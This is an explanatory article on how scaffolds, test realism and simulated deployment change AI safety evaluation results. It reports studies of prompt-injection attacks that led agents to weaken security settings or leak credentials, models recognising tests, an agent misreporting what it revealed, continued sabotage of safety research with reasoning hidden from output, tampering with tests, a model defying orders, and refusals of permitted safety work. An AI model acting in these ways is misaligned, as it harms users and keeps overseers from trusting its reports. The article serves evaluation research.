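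Comparisons between fast and slow planners need realistic timing. VAD, which averages 9.5 decisions per second, scores 42.35 on the standard Bench2Drive test, where the simulator waits for each decision. When Ji and colleagues counted its computing time, the score fell to 31.92. TCP, a lighter planner that kept up with the simulator's 20 steps per second, scored 42.63 under the same conditions, almost the same as when the simulator waited. Two planners that had been about equal were now more than ten points apart, although the method ignores latencies below 0.10 seconds and so may have missed a small loss for TCP.

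## The same AI model tested with different scaffolds

A language model's test results can change with its scaffold, just as the driving planners' scores changed once the test counted their computing time. Developers often publish safety scores for the bare model, which receives a question and returns an answer. Customers then use that model inside a scaffold, where the published score may not apply.

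### Six models and three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same test questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 4. The questions came from four benchmarks:

- BBQ tests for social bias. A short passage describes two people, and the question invites a stereotype. If the passage does not contain the answer, the model should say so.
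- TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer with a popular misconception.
- In the sycophancy questions, a user describes their views and asks for the model's opinion. The safe answer is the one that does not simply agree.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, mix harmful requests with harmless ones that look suspicious. The model should refuse only the harmful ones.

All but the last are multiple-choice tests. The scaffolds were simple versions of common designs:

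- With *ReAct*, the model reasons, may call a tool, reads the result and continues.
- In the *multi-agent* scaffold, the model drafts an answer, a second call to the same model criticises the draft, and the first may then revise it once.
- With *map-reduce*, the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a last call combines the results.

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe when the models were asked directly. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this share by 0.8 percentage points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

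Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to treat a scaffold as equivalent to direct questions if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within two points of zero. This is a stricter requirement than finding no significant difference, which can mean only that there were too few data. ReAct (−1.2 to −0.3) and the multi-agent scaffold (−1.4 to −0.3) both met it. The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents with powerful tools, because the model had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the question itself, and it used a tool in about a quarter of the runs.

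### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Most of the decline under map-reduce was on TruthfulQA, where the score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. A question of this kind might be what happens to swallowed chewing gum, with one option being that it stays in the stomach for seven years.

1. The model receives the question with its options and splits it into sub-questions, such as how the stomach treats gum.
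2. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, each answer one sub-question. They see neither the original question nor its options.
3. The last call receives the workers' answers and the full original question, and picks an option.

Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs to find out which steps received the lettered options. The options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step (some test items have none), in only 8 of the 423 worker inputs, and in 75 of the inputs to the last call.

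Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct question | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
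| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options probably explain much of the loss for four of the models, but none of it for Llama 4. The figure for GPT-5.2 is very uncertain (confidence interval 4% to 67%), and the added note may also have helped. Longer processing alone does not seem to be the cause. When Gringras asked models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same items.

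The drop is therefore partly caused by the measurement. People rarely attach lettered answers to their questions, so a map-reduce product usually has no options to lose. The scoring program also added to the drop for some models. With map-reduce, it could not find a valid choice in 5.7% of Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers and counted them as unsafe. Excluding such answers reduces the model's drop on these tests from 14.7 points to 10.7.

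But the same scaffold could also drop something that matters in real use. If a user writes "don't mention the diagnosis" in the middle of a long request, the workers may never see it. A rule in the system prompt would be more likely to reach them, since words from the system prompt reached every worker in the logged runs. Gringras recommends that auditors check how many safety instructions reach the workers instead of assuming they all do.

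### Multiple-choice and open questions

Answer format matters even when no scaffold breaks up the question. Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Test | Safe or correct with options | Safe or correct as open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

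A program extracted the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge graded the open ones, so the gaps between the two formats reflect changes in both what the models wrote and how it was scored. The gaps are still large enough to affect which model a buyer chooses. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.6 with answer options (57% against 42%) but worse without them (60% against 75%).

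Taking the options away from the workers lowered the scores, even though models do better on BBQ and TruthfulQA without options. This is probably because map-reduce still ends in a multiple-choice answer, so the last call has to choose between options using notes from workers who did not know what the options were. An open question has no such step, and the judge can accept any reasonable answer.

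### Opposite effects in one average

The multi-agent scaffold's average change was 0.8 points, but its effects on some benchmarks were much larger. It raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points and lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer. The critic had instructions to look for bias, and a model under such pressure can answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage is clear.

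To test the effect of these instructions, Gringras ran three chains that made the same four calls and differed only in how forceful the instruction to check for bias was. The mildest chain changed BBQ accuracy by less than four points for each of the six models, while the most forceful lowered it for all six, by between 2.3 and 22.0 points. So two scaffolds with the same structure can produce different safety scores because of a few sentences in their prompts.

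Scaffolds with the same design name can also affect scores very differently. In a small test with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered the score by 28 points on 50 BBQ questions. A map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a widely used framework, let its workers see the original question and lowered the score by only 4 points on the same questions.

The same scaffold can also raise one model's score and lower another's. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce raised the average score by 0.4 points, a statistically insignificant change, but Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and Llama 4 rose by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

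The sub-questions may explain these results. When splitting up a question, Opus 4.6 repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in half of the cases, and Llama 4 did so in a quarter. Both models agreed with the user much more often in those cases. Gringras found this pattern after the fact and does not claim that it is the cause. If it is, Llama 4's improvement is not very reassuring, because a model that normally agrees with almost everyone will agree less if its workers don't know what the user thinks.

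Gringras also calculates that scaffolds explain only 0.5% of the variation in the results, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks. This comparison understates the importance of scaffolds, because opposite effects cancel out in the 0.5% and the 15.1% partly reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others. Someone who plans to deploy Opus 4.6 with map-reduce needs to know about the 16.8-point difference.

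### Attacks on agents with tools

Unlike these benchmarks, *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) lets a model do harm with a tool. It hides malicious instructions in material an agent comes across while doing an ordinary job. For example, a setup guide may contain an instruction to weaken a security setting, or a web page may contain one to send private data elsewhere. Each of the 128 cases ran three times for each combination of model and scaffold, in an isolated environment with mock services. An attack counted as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted.

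Bai and colleagues ran four models in three publicly available scaffolds. The table gives the share of successful attacks.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. As with the small car, no fixed correction would convert one set of results into another, because moving from OpenClaw to Hermes made three of the models safer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro less safe.

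Scoring errors cannot explain all of this difference. GPT-5.4 judged whether each attack had succeeded, and its verdicts matched programmed checks in 89.7% of a sample of 360 runs. If the judge was wrong about a tenth of the time in both scaffolds and every error widened the gap for GLM-5.2, errors would account for about 20 of the 42 points, and GLM-5.2 would still be twice as vulnerable in OpenClaw.

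An agent can also look safer because it gets less done. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 94.5% of its ordinary tasks in OpenClaw but only 80.0% in Nanobot, so its lower attack rate in Nanobot may be partly due to stopping earlier. GLM-5.2 completed almost as many tasks in Nanobot (92.9%) as in OpenClaw (95.3%), so stopping earlier can explain little of its improvement.

Bai and colleagues suspect that the scaffolds differ in how they show the model where a text came from and who authorised it. In one case, GLM-5.2 released newly changed credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request in Nanobot. The researchers did not switch individual features on and off, so they could not establish which part of a scaffold caused the difference.

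### Why actions depend more on the scaffold than answers do

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a model's answers about described scenarios are poor evidence of what an agent will do. It compares answering a questionnaire with acting as an agent in terms of inputs, outputs, interaction with the environment and internal processing. In the paper's example, a questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, chat about research papers and one email that mentions an upgrade. Nobody would point out the conflict or offer it a choice between two answers. The paper concedes that its evidence is preliminary.

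Their argument helps explain why the scaffold had such different effects in the two studies. A test question contains everything the model needs, so a scaffold that passes on the whole question leaves the task much the same. In an attack, the scaffold determines whether the malicious text reaches the model and whether it is marked as a stranger's words or mixed in with the user's. The scaffold also supplies the tool that would do the damage, and may ask for confirmation before running it. Changing any of these can stop an attack even if the model stays the same.

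The two studies differ in more than the type of test, though. They used different models, and OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes are complete products, while Gringras's scaffolds were deliberately basic. Running question sets and attacks through the same scaffolds would show how much of the contrast comes from the type of test.

The results of tests with tools do not always depend heavily on the scaffold, either. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. For each model, the share of solved tasks differed by at most eight percentage points between scaffolds, although the number of tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out moderate differences. But success at programming is plausibly less sensitive to the scaffold than resistance to attack, because an agent can fix a failed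 program on its next attempt but cannot take back a password it has sent to a stranger.

### The same scenarios on two pipelines

Even testers who try to build the same test may get different results. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes a joint test in which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea examined whether agents leak private information during routine work. In one scenario, the agent must send an outside company a meeting summary, using notes that also discuss suing that company.

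The institutes shared 12 scenarios, three unnamed models, the scoring criteria and the AI judge. Both used a ReAct loop, but each wrote its own software. For example, Singapore's simulated user talked to the agent directly, while the Korean agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. The table gives the results for the six scenarios that the Korean institute designed.

| | Correctness criteria met, Singapore | Correctness criteria met, Korea | Runs that met every safety criterion, Singapore | Runs that met every safety criterion, Korea |
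|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 86.4% | 90.2% | 46% | 40% |
| Model B | 93.5% | 84.5% | 60% | 53% |
| Model C | 89.7% | 74.2% | 37% | 38% |

Model B was the safest on both pipelines, here and in Singapore's six scenarios. Model B was also the most accurate in Singapore, but Model A was the most accurate in Korea.

Some of the disagreement comes from how unfinished runs were counted. Singapore excluded 17 runs that had reached the length limit, eight of them Model C's, while no Korean run was cut off this way. If those eight runs had counted as meeting none of the correctness criteria, Model C would have scored 79.0% in Singapore, much closer to its Korean result. Models A and B would still have ranked in a different order in the two countries' tests. Because the pipelines differed in several ways at once, Baek and colleagues could not trace the remaining disagreement to a particular cause.

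### What the scorer can see

A scorer also needs to see what the agent did, because the agent's own account may be false. In one of the joint test's scenarios, an agent wrote to a new employee that the staff handbook was attached. The judge could see that the command used to send the email included no attachment, so it marked the task as failed. In another scenario, an agent told a customer about the company's internal risk flags and then reported that it had not revealed them, so a scorer who read only the final report would have recorded a safe run.

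*REDAgentBench* (2026) calls it a "Recognition-Execution Gap" when an agent states that it recognises a risk or a rule and then carries out the harmful action anyway. The HarnessRisk results show how common this can be. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 pointed out a security risk in 92.2% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 54.7%. These add up to 146.9%, so both must have happened in at least 46.9% of runs. In Hermes, the same model pointed out a risk in 61.9% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 23.8%. A test that scored the model's remarks instead of its actions would therefore have rated OpenClaw as safer, even though attacks succeeded more often there.

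The opposite mistake is to credit an agent for avoiding a risk it never encountered. One agent in the joint test had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing the secrets in them. It read only the titles, which the AI judge called an "effective protective measure", but a human reviewer objected that the agent's ability to remove secrets had not been tested. The institutes therefore also counted the safety criteria that never became relevant. For Model C in the Korean scenarios, these made up 2.5% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 19.1% in Korea's, so the safety score from Korea's runs rests on less evidence.

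Scorers can also wrongly count a scaffold's style as a change in behaviour. An earlier version of Gringras's paper used keyword rules to detect refusals, and these could count an agent's long reasoning as partial compliance with a harmful request. When Gringras compared the rules with an AI judge on five findings, the rules would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. One finding about DeepSeek changed from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 3.6.

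For agents that operate a computer through its screen, the test record may need to include screenshots. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that when two AI judges checked benchmark results without the screenshots, Codex changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude 13, and the judges found only about half as many correct solutions that the benchmark had wrongly rejected. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a score for how well others can reconstruct a safety result from its records. In an invented example, the raw record scored 0.542 and failed the proposed threshold for release, while a version with more detailed logging scored 0.667 and passed. The example illustrates the method but does not show that the threshold is set at the right level.

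### The case for a common scaffold

When scores vary by scaffold, the usual way to compare models is to run them all in the same one. Otherwise, a tester might compare MiniMax M3 in Hermes (14.8% of attacks succeeded) with GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw (54.7%) and attribute to the models a difference that comes largely from the software around them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* adds that testers should keep the exact versions of the operating system, applications and scaffold constant and publish them.

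This is sound advice for comparing models, but a shared scaffold may still favor some of them. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with four scaffolds, keeping each model's weights fixed. The scaffolds ranged from a plain chatbot to one that told the model to help users check its answers. Raters scored this help from 0 to 2 without knowing which scaffold had produced each transcript. The scaffold with that instruction raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.33 with all four. Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot.

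The study used 180 transcripts, or 15 per combination if evenly divided, so it could have missed small effects. But the difference between Claude and GPT-4o is not small, and a tester who used only the plain chatbot would have rated the two about equally. Vishwarupe and colleagues still recommend fixed scaffolds for comparisons, as long as testers say which deployed configurations their evidence covers.

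Testing models in the same several scaffolds gives better evidence about the models than testing them in one, if the rankings agree. In HarnessRisk, Kimi K2.6 was the most vulnerable of the four models in all three scaffolds, though by only 0.2 points in Hermes. Model B was the safest on both institutes' pipelines.

It still does not give the failure rate of a particular product. Testers need the product's own scaffold to measure that, so some developers now run safety tests inside their real coding tools. Testers also need to check that the intended model is answering. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy results for Gemini 3 Pro because the service had supplied answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

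## Running AI agents inside a real coding tool

Running a test inside the product's own scaffold removes one difference between the test and real use. It also removes some of the clues a model could use to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well there and differently elsewhere, in which case the result holds only for tests.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says the company sold about 590,000 cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's list of clues the software used, which included the position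 of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the software in *How They Did It* and attributed the opportunity to cheat to standardised tests that treated the car as a black box. Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass a test on real roads, with portable measuring equipment and randomly varying conditions. EUbusiness' *New mandatory car emissions tests* (2017) explains that this test complements the laboratory test and that the European Commission had proposed it before the scandal.

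Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. A language model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, for example if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search a model's reasoning and replies for remarks that it might be in a test. This misses models that recognize a test without saying so. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on such a measure but could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it.

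Researchers can also show a model a single transcript and ask whether it comes from a test, but this produces false alarms. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as a test. They prefer to show the model a test transcript beside a real one and ask which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the model picks the test, so it is 50% if the model cannot tell them apart. This method probably overstates what a model notices during a run, when it has no second transcript to compare and nobody asks.

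### An imitation of Claude Code

The UK AI Security Institute used both approaches in a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The study started from Petri, an open-source tool that has been part of Anthropic's assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to the company's *Donating open source Petri*. In Petri, a second language model, called the auditor, simulates the environment of the model under test by writing the system prompt, the user's messages and the results of tool calls. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try something different.

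Without guidance, the auditor tends to invent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and built a scaffold with similar tools and context management. The scaffold imitated a version of Claude Code that Anthropic might use internally. Inside it, the model worked as a research assistant on tasks that it could quietly do badly if it objected, such as producing training data to make an AI model less inclined to preserve itself. In some scenarios, the AI model to be changed was the assistant itself.

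The researchers found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 or an early version of Opus 4.5. An AI grader flagged a few runs, but all the ones that people reviewed were false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often openly refused to do the safety research, and these refusals give little evidence about whether the models would have sabotaged the work if they had accepted it.

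To find out how realistic the scaffold was, the researchers compared it with real work:

1. They collected records of the institute's own staff using Claude Code.
2. A language model summarised each record as a task.
3. The researchers ran these ordinary tasks in their scaffold, with the auditor playing the user and supplying the tool results.
4. They showed each of the three Claude models a real transcript and a simulated one, and asked which was more likely to come from a test.

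The early Opus 4.5 was the most accurate, at 62%. Most of the models scored below 50%, so they picked the real transcript as the test more often than not. A score far below 50% would mean that the model noticed a difference between the transcripts but drew the wrong conclusion from it, which a later model might not do.

On the sabotage scenarios, the same models could tell the simulated transcripts from real ones. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Models often mentioned a test and later reasoned as if the situation were real, so a mention does not show that the model acted on its suspicion. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

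### Clues in the environment and clues in the task

Souly and colleagues explain the contrast by separating two sources of suspicion. Some clues come from the environment, such as a user who writes oddly or a tool result that contradicts an earlier one. Others come from the task. A request to make an AI model care less about its own survival looks like a test even if every file is real. The scaffold had removed most of the environmental clues for these models, but it could not remove the clues in the task.

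They argue that clues from the task need not spoil a test. If deployed models receive the same tasks, they will have the same suspicions, and the test will still represent real use. Kissane and colleagues provide some support for this. When Sonnet 4.5 compared real conversations, it ranked those with harmful requests as the least realistic. Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also mentioned a test in about 1% of newly generated answers to such requests.

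But the argument works only if the test and real use contain the same tasks, and few coding agents currently receive requests to retrain themselves. It also assumes that the two kinds of clue work separately. An odd request could make a model suspicious in both settings and lead it to look more closely at the files. In real use, years of untidy project history may then convince it that the request is genuine, while in the test, one badly invented file may confirm its suspicion.

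### The institute's tests of newer models

UK AISI later tested early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in 297 scenarios. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* again reports no spontaneous sabotage. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, this result is more informative than the earlier one because these two models almost never refused the work.

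The institute also added a test that started models in the middle of a sabotage attempt, with earlier reasoning and actions in their history. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued after a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning did not match its visible output in 65% of cases. A model may rarely encounter such a history in real use, but the result shows that a model that commits no sabotage in one set of scenarios can still take part in it in others.

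When asked, all four newer models could reliably tell the institute's sabotage scenarios from deployment data. This result is not comparable with the earlier 62%, which was for ordinary tasks. The older models could already recognise sabotage scenarios. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a summary of the first study, states that models could "still reliably distinguish" its alignment tests from harmless real work. The institute's summary of the later tests gives no figure for ordinary tasks, so the two studies cannot show whether newer models had become better at spotting a simulated environment.

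### Real software and a simulated world

The missing comparison comes from Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They also replaced the imitation scaffold with the real one. Their system, DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness, where SWE stands for software engineering), can run a model inside Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the software's documentation, describes how it divides the work:

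1. The coding tool runs in an isolated container and supplies its own system prompt and tool definitions.
2. The tool also inserts reminders and details of its surroundings into the conversation. The auditor can rewrite these so that they fit the scenario.
3. When the model calls a tool, the auditor usually intercepts the call and invents the result. Only planning and bookkeeping tools really run.
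4. The auditor writes the user's messages.

In engineering terms, this is a software-in-the-loop test.

The paper's other method, *critique refinement*, improves what the auditor writes. Before each step, the auditor drafts a message or tool result. A copy of the model under test criticises anything that looks artificial, the auditor revises the draft, and the copy picks the more realistic version. In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of critique and revision, and the winning versions were then compared with one another.

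The table gives the realism win rate for both methods. In each case, the model under test was also the judge.

| Model | Mixed scenarios, plain Petri | Mixed scenarios, critique refinement | Coding scenarios, plain Petri | Coding scenarios, DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | not run | not run | 1% | 2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
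| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

There were 149 mixed scenarios but only 24 coding scenarios, 12 of which were rewordings of the other 12. DISH's gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Using both methods in the coding scenarios gave the highest rate for every model, but GPT-5.5's was still only 9%.

Critique refinement reduced how often models spoke of being in a test, but DISH did not. This fits the distinction between environment and task, since DISH changes only the software around the model, while critique refinement gives the auditor criticism it can use to make the story more believable.

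DISH is still useful despite its low win rates. The choice of scaffold strongly affected how often attacks succeeded in HarnessRisk, and testing in the deployed scaffold avoids that source of error even if the model detects the test. But Meridian Labs goes too far in describing the measured behaviour as what the deployed agent "would actually do", because the auditor still invents the user and most of the tool output.

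### Ordinary tasks with newer models

Ahlqvist and colleagues then repeated the institute's comparison on ordinary work, using 50 real Claude Code sessions from researchers at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. They had the auditor recreate each session from its first user message, and cut every transcript before the second user message so that a clumsy follow-up from the simulated user could not reveal that the session was a test.

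When Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 compared each recreation with the original session, they identified the test more than 80% of the time even with the best single method, which gave it a realism win rate below 20%. A second comparison paired each recreation with all 50 real sessions. With DISH, the test was correctly identified in 71% of pairs for Opus 4.8, 74% for Sonnet 4.6, 78% for Opus 4.7 and 56% for Haiku 4.5, a small model from the same generation as Sonnet 4.5.

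So the sabotage scenarios were recognisable all along, but the ordinary work seems to have changed. The institute's imitation scaffold nearly fooled the Claude models of 2025, while even a real one did not fool the larger models of 2026. The studies used different sessions and questions, so the 62% and the later figures are not strictly comparable. Haiku's result makes it less likely that the later sessions were simply easier to tell apart, although Haiku is a weaker model.

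The simulated tool results probably gave the test away, and perhaps the auditor's wording of the request did too, since the prompt and tools were real. Kissane and colleagues had found similar clues when they gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The judge then flagged tests as "too clean" much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often. A larger simulated project has more details that the auditor must keep consistent. On a real machine they stay consistent automatically, but testers have to make sure that the agent cannot do real damage.

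### Implausible tasks and simulated people

A real scaffold does little to make an implausible scenario believable. Kissane and colleagues tested this with a scenario in which an agent that could block its own shutdown was warned that a newer model was about to replace it. Even with the library of real material, the realism win rate was near zero. Rewriting the scenario as part of a longer research project raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3%. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes another attempt to make the task itself more believable, in which software prepares a scenario's files, tools and plan before the auditor begins.

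Simulated users are another weak point. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor many examples of messages from real users in unusual or vulnerable situations, but the user messages it wrote were hardly more realistic. The user's style matters less for a coding agent, which may work for an hour after one instruction. It matters more in a test of whether a model flatters a distressed person, because the user's messages are most of what the model sees. Some developers avoid the problem by starting from recorded conversations with real users.

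Making a test more realistic can also change what it tests. With critique refinement, the auditor followed its original instructions less closely, especially with GPT-5.5, where adherence fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains in realism remained when the researchers counted only scenarios in which adherence had barely fallen, so the lower adherence does not account for them.

In one scenario, GPT-5.5 monitored a power station. In the original version, it found that managers were reporting false emissions, and it disobeyed orders by alerting the regulator. In the refined version, emissions were within the permitted limits, a manager was available and nobody told the model to stand down. It raised a single authorised alert. The refined version is more believable, but it no longer shows what GPT-5.5 does under the pressure that made it defy orders.

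Critique refinement also lets the model under test help design its own test. The model could cheat by steering the auditor towards harmless scenarios or leaving a signal for itself. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but did not investigate it in depth.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Hiding tests matters most if models behave differently when they recognise one, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments. Abdelnabi and Salem made models more or less aware of a test, which changed their safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about a test changed how often a model acted covertly. But when Knecht and colleagues added or removed such reasoning in models with public weights,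 the answers changed little or not at all.

More realistic tests also leave open whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The library of real material raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests for reward hacking, which here meant tampering with a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Sonnet 4.5's rate of tampering did not change significantly. This is modest evidence against a strong effect of realism, but the judge still identified about two tests in three. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which setting it is in.

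After critique refinement, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved worse, while GPT-5.5 behaved better. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a shorter account of the same work, notes a similar split in other research, where lower awareness of being tested went with more misbehaviour in Claude models and less in some others. If this pattern is real, models do not always behave better when they recognise a test, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which polluted less during emissions tests. Some may behave worse, possibly because they take the scenario for fiction and play along.

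The refined tests cannot show how much of the change came from awareness, because the scenarios changed too. In one, Sonnet 4.6 was the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. The original system prompt made this explicit, and the model refused nine times. The refined prompt read like one for ordinary shop software, and a customer asked for sellers with good reviews. Sonnet 4.6 searched and returned a ranked list, then stopped itself a turn later. It may have been less suspicious of a test, or it may have taken longer to notice the harm. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the scenario fixed and change only what the model believes about it. They would also need to consider the opposite error, since some models mistook a real environment for a simulated one in the summer of 2026.

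Watching a model do real work is the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic responded to the model's frequent remarks about testing with a pilot among its own staff and with isolated environments that Anthropic believed the model could not distinguish from real use. He doubts that this counts as a remedy. A pilot has real users and real files, but an agent doing ordinary work may go months without a good opportunity for sabotage, whereas a car burns fuel whenever it is driven.

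## Predicting a new model's behaviour from recorded conversations

A pilot shows how a model behaves with real people only after they have started using it. To predict a new model's behaviour before release, researchers at OpenAI have it continue conversations that ChatGPT users had with its predecessor. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It produces forecasts that the company can check after release, such as 16 cases of help with violent wrongdoing per 100,000 replies.

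### From old conversations to a forecast

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
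4. A language model grades each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader counts the same misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

Most safety tests use deliberately difficult prompts, so their failure rates do not predict how often ordinary users will see a failure. Researchers therefore cannot check those rates in the same way.

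Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as hateful text, and dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. The sample left out business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of what people do with the models.

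### How close the forecasts came

In the main test, GPT-5.4 continued users' recorded conversations with GPT-5.2. The researchers improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, but finalised their forecasts before looking at its real misbehaviour rates. They later corrected two errors in the figures they compared the forecasts with, both of which had made the simulation look better. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 behaviours.

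| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

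Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. This is less impressive than it sounds, because common misbehaviour tends to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same worked about as well. The simulation beat this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better.

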